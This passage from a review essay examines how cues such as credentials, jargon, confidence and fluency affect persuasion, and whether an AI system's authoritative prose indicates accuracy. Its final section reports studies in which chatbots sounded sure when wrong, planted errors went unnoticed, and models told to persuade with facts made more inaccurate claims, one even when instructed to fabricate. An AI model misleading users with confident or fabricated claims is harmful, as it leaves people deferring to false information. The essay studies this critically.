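Better credentials raised support for the plaintiff by 27 percentage points when the testimony was complex, but lowered it by 19 points when the testimony was simple. Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors rely on the content of the evidence if they can evaluate it, and otherwise on the witness's credentials.

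The verdicts are weaker evidence than Cooper and colleagues suggest. They report a p-value of .001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split the votes at least this unevenly. The groups contained 12 and 16 jurors, so the percentages must correspond to 11 of 12 and about 10 of 16. Fisher's test gives about 0.18 for those numbers, or nearly one time in five. Two of the group sizes in the article may have been swapped, since 10 of 16 is 62.5% while 9 of 14 is 64%, but swapping them back only changes the result to 0.17.

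The more important test is whether credentials mattered more when the testimony was complex than when it was simple. The article reports a chi-square of 6.91 (p below .01), but recalculating it from the votes gives about 4.4 (p of about .04). That is still significant by the usual standard, but if one more of the 12 jurors who heard complex testimony from the impressive expert had voted for the company, p would have risen to about .1.

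There were also fewer than 54 independent observations, because the jurors watched in 19 groups of two to eight, and the researchers assigned whole groups to a version of the trial. The jurors weren't allowed to talk and gave their verdicts individually, so they probably didn't influence one another much. But people watching together can still react to one another's sighs and laughter, and any such influence makes the p-values too small.

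The jurors' probability estimates are better evidence than their yes-or-no votes because a 0-to-100 scale captures more information. With complex testimony, the impressive expert had a 47-point advantage, and the reported p-value for the dependence on complexity was below .001. But even these published statistics are inconsistent. One implies that individual jurors' estimates had a standard deviation of about 32 points. Another implies about 51, which is impossible on this scale with these averages. The effect may well be real, but the experiment needs a larger replication before anyone bases policy on it.

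It is also unclear how much the difficult words reduced jurors' understanding. Pilot participants rated the complex testimony 9.3 out of 10 for difficulty and the simple version 5.2. But jurors averaged 7.3 out of 10 on a true-or-false test of the evidence, and their scores didn't differ between versions. The test may have been too easy to reveal a difference, especially since guessing would average 5.

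The difficult words themselves may have worked as a cue. The impressive expert persuaded more jurors in jargon than in plain English, although the information was the same. Cooper and colleagues suggest that jargon and credentials together may have seemed more convincing than either alone, or that an eminent professor who spoke simply disappointed jurors who expected something grander. By contrast, people in Ratneshwar and Chaiken's pilot thought less of sources whose messages they could not understand. The speaker's credentials may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this directly. Listeners who can't follow an eminent professor may assume that the subject is difficult, but they may assume that an unknown speaker is just bad at explaining.

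### Meaningless equations and irrelevant brain science

An equation can make an author look intelligent even when it is irrelevant to the subject. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of the research in two real abstracts from 0 to 100. One described how a group of foragers in the Torres Strait shared food, and the other how a criminal record affected job applicants. Eriksson added a sentence about a mathematical model to one abstract, chosen at random. The equation came from a paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in the abstract.

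The extra sentence raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, but the gain depended on the reader's field:

| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The gap between the first group and the humanities and social science group is about 8 points, and the published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 14. A preference for longer abstracts might explain why the sentence helped at all, but not the differences between fields, because everyone saw the same sentence.

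This comes closer to testing claim B than the courtroom experiment does, because Eriksson compared people instead of situations. But the people differed in training, and all of them had postgraduate degrees, so even those impressed by the nonsense were highly educated. Experience of reading research didn't help either. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Being able to read equations, or perhaps being used to them, seems to have protected the scientists. Eriksson notes that the experiment didn't isolate mathematical training, and that some other difference between the fields could be responsible. Reasoning ability is one possibility, but the study didn't test it.

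Deena Weisberg and colleagues found something similar with brain science in 2008. They asked people how satisfying they found short explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations described a mechanism, and bad ones restated the finding. Half of each kind also contained neuroscience that added nothing to the explanation. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (2024) describes three experiments with different groups, the first with 81 novices.

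People without expertise found explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience. The effect was largest for bad explanations, according to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, a review of how scientific ideas shape beliefs. In experiments the review describes, people who compared two explanations side by side usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. Eriksson notes that neuroscience experts found the explanations no better with the irrelevant material, and sometimes worse.

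*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) lists several later studies that reproduced the effect of the text, including some by other research groups. Across the experiments since then, the effect seems mild, and it changes how satisfying people find an explanation more than how convincing they find it or what verdict they reach. A satisfying explanation doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind, so these studies are weaker evidence about persuasion than their popularity suggests.

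A related and more famous idea, that pictures of brains are especially persuasive, has little support. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on an earlier experiment in which a brain image made text more credible. When that failed, they repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no effect. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, also found little support for a special power of brain images. They point out that Weisberg's 2008 experiments, which people often cite as evidence for it, used no images. A cue that seems likely to impress people may not do so, so each one needs to be tested separately.

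Like Eriksson's experiment, Weisberg's compares people with and without relevant training, so it can't separate reasoning ability from knowledge of the subject.

### From situations to people

If poor comprehension makes people rely on expertise, and less intelligent people comprehend less, then less intelligent people should rely on expertise more. This argument is reasonable, but it needs some extra assumptions, and even when these hold the effect may be small.

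Suppose an impressive manner adds c₁ points of persuasion for a listener who can't follow the argument and c₀ points for one who can. If a share p of some group can't follow, the average gain in that group is

gain = p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₀

Write p_L for the share who can't follow among people with lower test scores and p_H for the share among people with higher scores. Subtracting one group's gain from the other's leaves

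difference in gain = (p_L − p_H) × (c₁ − c₀)

Claim B is true if an impressive manner persuades lower scorers more than higher scorers. Suppose, as an invented example, that the manner adds 20 points of persuasion for someone who can't follow the argument and 5 for someone who can. If 70% of the lower scorers and 40% of the higher scorers can't follow the corrosion calculation, the manner adds an average of 15.5 points among the lower scorers and 11 among the higher scorers. Comprehension makes a difference of 15 points in this example, but intelligence makes a difference of only 4.5, because each group includes many people who can follow the calculation and many who can't.

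Cooper and colleagues had 54 participants, but an experiment with four equal groups would need nearly 4,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, assuming individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points.

The formula also suggests that Claim B should be strongest for arguments of medium difficulty, which many higher scorers can follow and many lower scorers cannot. p_L and p_H are both close to 0 for a very simple argument, which almost everyone can follow, and both close to 1 for advanced mathematics, which almost no one can. In either case the difference in gain is near zero, so both groups should rely about equally on how expert the speaker seems.

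All this assumes that more and less able listeners use the cue in the same way when they can't follow the argument, but they may not. To give extra weight to the Carnegie Commission, a listener has to know or guess that it is more expert than a high-school class, remember who wrote the report while listening, and adjust the conclusion accordingly. Those steps require some knowledge and thought. If less able listeners take them less often, c₁ is smaller for them, which can cancel or even reverse the effect of their poorer comprehension.

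An older study by Orloff, which did measure IQ, suggests that something like this may happen. Persuasion followed perceived credibility less closely among participants with low IQ scores than among the others. Claim B predicts the opposite, since the more people rely on how expert a speaker seems, the more closely their opinions should follow their impression of the speaker.

Orloff's result would fit Rhodes and Wood's finding on claim A if lower scorers are easier to influence partly because they distinguish less between good and bad speakers. Discounting a speaker who seems to know little is one way listeners protect themselves, and more able listeners may do it more.

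Still, this evidence is not enough to reject claim B. It is a single old result, and listeners rated the speaker's credibility themselves; the experimenter did not assign it. In the Missouri experiment, strong arguments raised students' opinions of both the proposal and the author's qualifications. If more able listeners are better at recognising strong arguments, their opinions of the proposal and the speaker will both rise and fall with the quality of the argument, even if they give no weight to expertise. Lower scorers could also show a weaker link between the two opinions if they used the rating scales less consistently. Either explanation would produce Orloff's pattern, so the pattern does not show how much an impressive speaker adds to persuasion.

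The evidence for claim B is so far indirect and fairly weak. There is decent evidence that people rely more on apparent expertise when they don't understand a message. Ratneshwar and Chaiken's experiments are the cleanest example, and the meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues provides the broadest support. If less able people respond to the same cues as everyone else, claim B would follow for arguments of middling difficulty, and it seems more likely than not that some small effect of this kind exists. But nobody has shown it with a proper measure of intelligence. That would take a reasoning test, randomly assigned speaker credentials, messages at several levels of difficulty and a few thousand listeners.

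## How well can people tell who is intelligent or expert?

Less able people are probably worse at telling real intelligence from apparent intelligence (claim C), but researchers have measured only small differences. Almost none of the studies included speakers whose manner was misleading, although claim C is mainly about such speakers.

### Judging strangers from a one-minute video

The most direct test is *The good judge of intelligence*, by Christoph Heine, Johannes Zimmermann, Daniel Leising and Michael Dufner. Hedrih (2026) describes its design in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*. In Germany, 198 people each watched 50 one-minute videos of strangers doing things like reading a weather report aloud or explaining the word "symmetry", and rated each stranger's intelligence on a five-point scale after the video. Viewers and strangers had taken the same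 three ability tests, so the researchers could compare each viewer's ratings with the strangers' scores.

More intelligent viewers judged intelligence more accurately. RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a forum post about the study, reports a correlation of about 0.21. With 198 people, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.07 to 0.34. At 0.21, about 57 of every 100 people in the top half for intelligence would also be in the top half for accuracy, compared with 50 by chance. Skill at reading emotions predicted accuracy about as well as intelligence did, but empathy, openness and gender didn't predict it.

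The true correlation may be somewhat higher. Each viewer's accuracy score is based on only 50 ratings, so it contains a lot of chance error, which shrinks the correlation. About 72% of the viewers were university students, whose test scores probably vary less than other people's, which also shrinks it. Many of the students were studying psychology and may have known what to look for, so the result may not apply to the general public.

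The accurate judges relied most on what the strangers said and how clearly they pronounced their words. Clear pronunciation is part of a speaker's manner and can be taught, but it helped here because the strangers who spoke clearly also tended to score higher. The same judges might do worse than other people with a speaker who had trained for the stage, because they would give more weight to the speaker's clear pronunciation. So more able listeners may be better at judging intelligence partly because they respond more to some source cues, which is the opposite of what one would expect from claim B.

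The correlation is typical in size. *Intelligence and Interpersonal Sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2011) pooled 38 samples with 2,988 people and found a correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and reading other people accurately. The analysis covers many kinds of judgment, such as what someone is feeling, so it supports claim C only indirectly. According to *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions*, it is still unclear whether people who judge others well in one domain also do so in others.

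A person's voice can mislead even people who judge others for a living. In the experiments in *The Sound of Intellect*, people rated job candidates as more competent, thoughtful and intelligent when they heard a candidate's pitch than when they read it, although the candidate's intelligence was the same either way. Professional recruiters also gave higher ratings when they heard the pitch.

### When people know who got the answer right

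People are much better at judging who is expert when they know whether someone got something right. *Who knows what?* (Mercier, Morin and colleagues, 2026) studied this with trivia quizzes. (The first author is Marius Mercier. Hugo Mercier, the critic of claims about gullibility, is a co-author.) A participant might learn that a stranger knew who created Iron Man, and then guess which of 14 other questions about superheroes the stranger had answered correctly.

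Doing this well takes some statistical sense, because a right answer to an easy question reveals little. Suppose half of all bridge inspectors are skilled. Skilled inspectors get an easy question right 98% of the time and a hard one 40% of the time, while the others manage 90% and 5%. After a single answer, the chance that an inspector is skilled should change from 50% to:

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
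|---|---|---|
| Easy | 52% | 17% |
| Hard | 89% | 39% |

The researchers' model extends this reasoning to a continuous scale of competence:

P(correct) = Φ((θ − β) / ε)

Here θ is the person's competence, β is the difficulty of the question and ε is the amount of luck. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the gap between competence and difficulty into a probability, which is 50% when the two are equal. Bayes' rule then gives the person's probable competence based on their answer.

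In the first study, participants' average guesses accounted for 75% of the variation in what the strangers were likely to know. In the second, which included wrong answers as well as right ones, they accounted for 83%. The model also matched the guesses better than simpler rules did, such as assuming that someone who gets a question right can answer everything easier. Participants didn't need to know the answers themselves, since even the lowest-scoring 30% could tell which questions were hard.

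*Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy* (Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues, 2026) tried the same thing with mental arithmetic and looked separately at people who were bad at it. In the second study, the average predictions of all 354 participants accounted for 79% of the variation in the true probabilities, and those of the 30% with the lowest arithmetic scores accounted for 78%.

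This is good evidence against a broad version of claim C, in which less able people are bad at judging competence. But arithmetic is only one part of intelligence, and an average over roughly 100 people can be accurate even when each of them makes large errors. More importantly, the researchers told participants whether each answer was right and withheld the answers themselves, so that participants' own arithmetic couldn't affect the result. At a town meeting about corrosion, people have to work out for themselves who is right, which is the hard part. Weak arithmetic doesn't seem to stop people from learning from someone's record, but it could easily stop them from finding out what that record is.

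People also seem worse at choosing what to ask. In a third trivia study, 296 people picked the question they would most like a stranger to answer next. The most informative question is usually one that the stranger has an even chance of getting right. Participants picked informative questions only somewhat more often than they would have at random. A crude rule of asking something harder after a right answer and something easier after a wrong one predicted their choices slightly better than the full model did.

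The arithmetic study also tested whether people use speed as a cue. Strangers who solved a problem under a 20-second limit were somewhat better at other problems than those who had 40 seconds, but participants made little or no use of this. By contrast, *Who knows what?* cites a meta-analysis in which people judging competence relied on speaking speed, which is only weakly related to competence, and on eye contact, which is unrelated to it.

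### Displays of knowledge in court

Jurors rarely learn whether an expert's answers were right. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015) describes an experiment in which 136 psychology students watched a five-minute video of an expert testifying that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. Forensic psychologists played the expert, using one of two scripts. In the high-knowledge script, the expert had better credentials, testified more clearly, knew the case better and claimed never to have been wrong.

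The students rated the expert's knowledge higher with the high-knowledge script (39.8 on a scale from 5 to 50) than with the other (36.0). But the script made no significant difference to the sentence they favoured or to how dangerous they thought the murderer was. They liked the more knowledgeable expert less, although the p-value of .020 meets one of the thresholds the researchers set and misses another.

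Expertise may still influence jurors. With about 68 students per script, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation, and would often have missed anything smaller. The scripts changed perceived knowledge by slightly less than that, so any effect on the sentence was probably too small for this experiment to find. Each student also saw only one expert, and may have assumed that anyone the court allowed to testify knew enough. In Cooper's mock trial, credentials seemed to matter only when the testimony was hard to follow.

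The experiment tests whether people respond to a display of knowledge, not whether they can tell if the knowledge is real. It isn't really a test of claim C, because the same psychologists played both versions and so didn't differ in what they knew.

### The confidence heuristic

Listeners who can't check an answer can still notice how confident the speaker sounds. This cue is useful if the speaker, whether a person or an AI system, sounds more confident about answers that are more likely to be right. An engineer who is certain about steel but hesitant about concrete gives listeners a reason to trust the claims about steel more. Psychologists call the match between confidence and accuracy calibration. The confidence heuristic, which is the assumption that a more confident speaker knows more, works badly when calibration is poor.

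In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence made an adviser seem more knowledgeable, and in the third experiment it also affected how many correct calls the students thought the adviser had made.

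An invented example shows the problem with that preference. Two advisers each predicted that the same ten stocks would rise, and seven did. One gave every stock a 70% chance of rising, and the other gave every stock 95%. They made the same number of correct calls, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0, so a lower score is better.

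70% adviser: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

95% adviser: 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27

Someone who knew nothing about stocks and said 50% every time would score 0.25. The confident adviser's forecasts score worse than that, and a client who believed them would take far too much risk.

In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoy hard thinking (those high in "need for cognition") seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more than other students did. This is evidence against the idea that confidence mainly sways people who don't like to think.

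Honest speakers can be badly calibrated too. According to Wixted and Wells (2017), mistaken eyewitness identifications contributed to over 70% of the 349 wrongful convictions that DNA tests had overturned in the United States since 1989, and most of those witnesses sincerely believed what they said. Psychologists used to conclude that an eyewitness's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a review in which 18 of 31 studies found no significant correlation between the two.

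Wixted and Wells found that a witness's confidence is informative when the witness first identifies someone, but not later, according to Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*. By the time of the trial, the witness may have identified the same person several times and grown more certain each time without learning anything new.

Confidence also becomes a worse guide to competence when people are rewarded for showing it. Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe a confidence "arms race" among politicians. If voters favour the candidate who seems surest, each candidate gains by showing more confidence than the others. Once they all sound certain, confidence no longer helps voters pick out the competent ones.

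Listeners trust confident speakers less after learning that they were wrong. The British Psychological Society's digest describes an experiment with two witnesses to a car accident. At first, people found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unsure witness more credible. The paper the digest describes, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), attributes the reversal to calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. The confident witness's mistake showed that this witness could be sure and wrong. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found the same in a choice between opposing witnesses. They suggest that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn how well the two match.

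This protection works only if someone exposes the error, and even then it may fail if the speaker showed confidence through manner instead of words. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared verbal and nonverbal expressions of confidence. In Harvard Business Review's *Research: When Overconfidence Is an Asset, and When It's a Liability* (2018), Meikle says that candidates who expressed their confidence nonverbally remained the most trusted even after people learned that it was excessive. One likely reason is that a firm voice and a relaxed posture are not definite claims that could turn out to be false.

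Using calibration also takes mental effort, because a listener has to remember how sure the speaker was about each statement and compare that with what turned out to be true. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that five- and six-year-olds judged speakers by their confidence and accuracy, but only adults used calibration. Adults became worse at using it when they had to do a second task at the same time. Lower reasoning ability may have the same effect as this distraction, which would support claim C, but the experiments didn't compare adults with different test scores.

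### The novice's problem

If two engineers disagree about the bridge cables and sound equally sure, each kind of evidence that Goldman offers the novice can help but can also fail.

Goldman divides the statements in experts' arguments into exoteric ones, which a novice can check, and esoteric ones, which only specialists can. "The last inspection was in 2015" is exoteric, while most of what matters in a corrosion calculation is esoteric. Noticing who rebuts whom is an unreliable substitute for checking the statements, because a rebuttal can sound decisive to a lay audience even when a metallurgist would recognize it as nonsense.

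Counting experts is more promising, provided that they don't copy each other. Suppose each expert is right about a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely at the outset. If three experts independently reach the same answer, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If two of them always repeat the first, the probability stays at 70%. By Goldman's test, an extra expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would be more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. Devoted followers who would agree either way add none, however many there are.

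A novice may not be able to tell whether people who agree are independent researchers or followers. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) note in *How wise is the crowd* that people tend to take agreement as a sign that a group is accurate and competent, although the usual theory of crowd wisdom gives only limited support for this inference.

A credential is testimony from a university or professional body that someone is competent. A novice still has to decide whether to trust that institution, though this is often easier than judging the person directly. Credentials also rarely settle a dispute between two qualified people. For example, two engineers who disagree about whether a cable will corrode may both have engineering degrees, but neither may have studied corrosion in that type of cable.

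Experts' interests can be more informative. If the engineer who wants new cables works for a firm that makes them, residents have a reason to discount that advice, though people with something to gain are often right. The other engineer may have an interest too, if they work for the council that would have to pay for the cables. A whole profession can also share a bias, and a novice who compares its members won't notice it.

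Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can check now may become checkable by anyone later. Hardly anyone today can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there in 2130 will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer whose earlier predictions came true deserves trust about the next one, even from people who can't follow the mathematics. Marius Mercier's experiments suggest that people with weak skills can use track records well.

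However, checkable predictions are scarce in many fields. An engineer who predicts how long a bridge cable will last may retire before anyone knows whether the prediction was right, because a cable can last for decades. Luck is also easy to mistake for skill when there are many experts. If 1,000 people guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them will get all ten right.

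### Obscure gurus and persuasive cranks

Obscure writing makes the novice's problem worse, because it can increase an expert's reputation. In *The Guru Effect*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2010) tries to explain why readers often think a text is profound when they have failed to understand it. Readers assume that an admired author has something important to say, so they work hard to find meaning in unclear passages. Finding one seems to confirm that the author is deep, although much of the thinking was the reader's, and readers who find none can blame themselves.

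Admirers then make each other more confident. Each takes other intelligent people's admiration for the author as evidence, though the others may understand no more. The author's reputation keeps growing, but most of this agreement counts for little by Goldman's test.

Sperber offers a theory, not an experiment, and writing can also be obscure for innocent reasons. Most people can't read a physics paper, but they are still right to believe physicists. Nothing in Sperber's account suggests that less intelligent people are more vulnerable. If anything, it describes people willing to struggle through difficult books, who are probably better educated than average.

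In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander describes reading, as a novice, Immanuel Velikovsky's radical new chronology of the ancient world. He found Velikovsky convincing, then the critics, then the replies to the critics. Reading other fringe historians finally changed his mind. They were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong.

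Alexander concluded that, in ancient history, finding an argument convincing told him almost nothing about whether it was true. Someone in that position, he argues, should ignore such arguments and keep their existing view. Bayes' rule supports this:

odds after the argument = odds before × (chance that a true claim would convince you / chance that a false claim would convince you)

Suppose a specialist and a novice each hear an argument for a surprising claim that has a 10% chance of being true. True claims of this kind convince both of them 90% of the time, but false ones convince the specialist 30% of the time and the novice 80% of the time. If the argument convinces them both, the specialist should raise the probability to 25%, but the novice should raise it only to about 11%. Someone who is equally likely to be convinced by true and false claims should not change the probability at all.

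This somewhat supports Hugo Mercier's view that people who can't evaluate a message should become more stubborn. It also makes stubbornness look less like a failure of reasoning. Residents who say "I can't answer that, but I still don't believe it" may have learned from experience that a clever speaker can convince them of a claim whether or not it is true.

However, the policy blocks true conclusions as well as false ones. If the cables are about to fail, residents who ignore the engineer's argument will leave them in place. The policy also protects whatever people already believe. Someone who grew up believing Velikovsky's chronology would have the same reason to ignore professional historians.

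Alexander accepts part of this. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and reserves the policy mainly for elaborate arguments in fields he knows little about. This reduces the policy's drawbacks, but it requires people to know where their own judgment is poor, and they may be wrong about that too.

Even a novice who is right to remain unconvinced may have reason to act. Suppose that replacing good cables costs the town 1 unit, while leaving failing cables in place costs 50. Replacement is then worthwhile if the chance that the cables are failing is above about 2%, and the unconvinced novice's estimate was 11%. But residents who always reason this way give speakers an incentive to exaggerate the danger. It would be cheaper to ignore both engineers' speeches and pay a third engineer, unconnected to either, to inspect the cables.

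## Does sounding authoritative mean that an AI system is right?

An AI system's authoritative manner is weak evidence that a particular answer is right, because the system sounds almost as authoritative when it is wrong. But current systems answer many questions more accurately than their users could, so people who conclude that a system is competent are often correct.

### Why the cues carry less information

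A cue is evidence for an answer only if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. Among people, an expert manner often does, because it is hard to fake. Someone who knew nothing about corrosion would struggle to talk smoothly for ten minutes about how water gets into a bundle of steel wires. A coached witness can manage it, which is why Goldman distrusts smoothness, but coaching takes time and money.

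A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. It can write polished prose as easily when the content is false as when it is true, so by Bayes' rule the polish should hardly affect how likely readers think the answer is to be right.

Suppose people speak fluently 80% of the time when they are right and 40% of the time when they are wrong. If a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, hearing someone state it fluently raises that chance to 67%. If a model writes fluently 99% of the time when it is right and 98% of the time when it is wrong, reading the same claim in the model's fluent prose raises the chance only to 50.3%.

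Users may still have good reason to believe the model. If it gets 90% of such questions right, then a fluent answer is about 90% likely to be right, but the evidence for that is the model's record, and the fluency adds almost nothing to it. Fluency can help a listener tell which of two engineers is bluffing, but it is much less useful for choosing between two answers from the same chatbot.

### What users can tell from an explanation

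*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell from a model's prose when it is wrong. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions were exam-style multiple choice or trivia, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old now.

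The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, which is roughly the probability that the model assigned to its own answer being correct. Chatbots don't normally display this number. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Users' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models therefore contained a fair amount of information about their own reliability that mostly didn't reach users.

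Users also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The study's design may have exaggerated this, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, so someone with an accurate idea of its usual performance would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why users were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

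In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were about as badly calibrated as everyone else. Their estimates of the model's accuracy were off by about 29 percentage points on average.

Even so, deferring to the models was mostly sensible. On the multiple-choice questions, users saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. They scored 51% with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM 2, almost the same as the models. Steyvers and colleagues cite an earlier test in which people without specialist knowledge scored 35% on similar questions. When users overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Being more sceptical would not have helped these users much, because they had little knowledge with which to judge the answers.

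Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the explanations may sound so sure because of how models are trained. Developers adjust models to produce the answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The explanations may also sound sure because, once a model has written an answer, the words most likely to follow are ones that support it. Experiments have not settled whether either account is correct, and both could be.

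### Fluency and technical vocabulary

Good evidence, including the experiments on repetition, shows that statements seem truer when they are easier to process. The evidence about fluent AI answers is less direct. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained plausible errors that the researchers had planted. The people who accepted the most errors often copied whole sections. Some hesitated over an answer and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the error anyway. Asking again is a weak check, because the reply comes from the same source and is just as fluent. All the chatbot's answers were fluent, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors people would have caught in clumsier prose.

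*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which users responded much more to whether an AI answer was consistent with itself than to whether it was correct. Checking for consistency is reasonable, since two contradictory statements can't both be true, but a chatbot can give the wrong voter registration deadline and then build a consistent plan around it.

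There seems to be very little direct evidence on how technical vocabulary in AI answers affects users. When people use jargon, its effect may depend on who is speaking, since it seemed to help the eminent professor in Cooper's mock trial and hurt the less distinguished one. If the same is true of AI systems, difficult words will impress users who already think highly of the system and annoy those who don't.

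Technical vocabulary is probably weaker evidence of accuracy when it comes from an AI system than when it comes from a person. A person usually picks up the vocabulary of metallurgy by studying metallurgy, so using it is some evidence of knowledge. A language model can write in the vocabulary of almost any field, even when it has the facts wrong. If a chatbot mentions "hydrogen embrittlement" in an answer about bridge cables, that shows the model has learned how people write about steel, but it doesn't show that these cables are unsafe.

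### Length

Longer explanations make people more confident in an AI system's answer without making them better at judging it. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 people explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest were about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

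People were more confident after short explanations than after the nine-word versions, and most confident after long ones. But for a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the nine-word versions, a difference small enough to be chance. A hundred words of reasoning apparently didn't help these readers spot mistakes.

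An explanation of a model's reasoning can help experts because it gives them more to check for errors. These readers mostly lacked the knowledge to do that, so they could use the explanation only as a cue to whether the answer was right.

Long, detailed advice can also hide what is missing. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. The advice came from GPT-4, but the researchers had removed one key step from each plan. In the second of their two studies, they randomly assigned 300 people to plan with or without the advice, and receiving it raised people's confidence both in the AI system and in themselves. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the missing step. An omission can be harder to notice than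 a false statement because the reader must already know what should be there.

### Density of facts

The largest study of AI persuasion so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that models persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the study, 76,977 adults in the UK either discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models or joined a comparison group. The models were told to argue for a particular position, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after.

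The researchers randomly varied the strategy each model had to follow. Telling a model only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy they tried. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in the conversations, 466,769 in all. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the study's conditions. But the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so other things that changed with the instructions may explain some of the effect. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found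 that the number of claims could account for much of the advantage AI systems had over expert human persuaders. The number of claims also predicted which of the humans were more persuasive.

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional human checkers, rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also had a second model choose the most promising of several candidate replies from two open Llama models, one small and one large. On average, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

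The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined all the most persuasive settings:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (calculated) | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Accurate claims per conversation (calculated) | 4.7 | 15.5 |

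Someone talking to the most persuasive system would hear about three times as many true claims as usual and about seven times as many false ones. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so 22 claims works out to about one every 25 seconds. Hardly anyone, however intelligent, could check claims at that speed.

The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. Across the whole study, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the total number of claims was taken into account. The errors seem more like a by-product of making so many claims.

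It is also unclear whether people were treating the number of facts as a cue. They may have changed their minds because they heard 15 relevant truths, which is a good reason to do so. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give people equally long lists of good and bad evidence and see whether the bad evidence persuaded them less. The instruction to make things up was a poor test of this, because it raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

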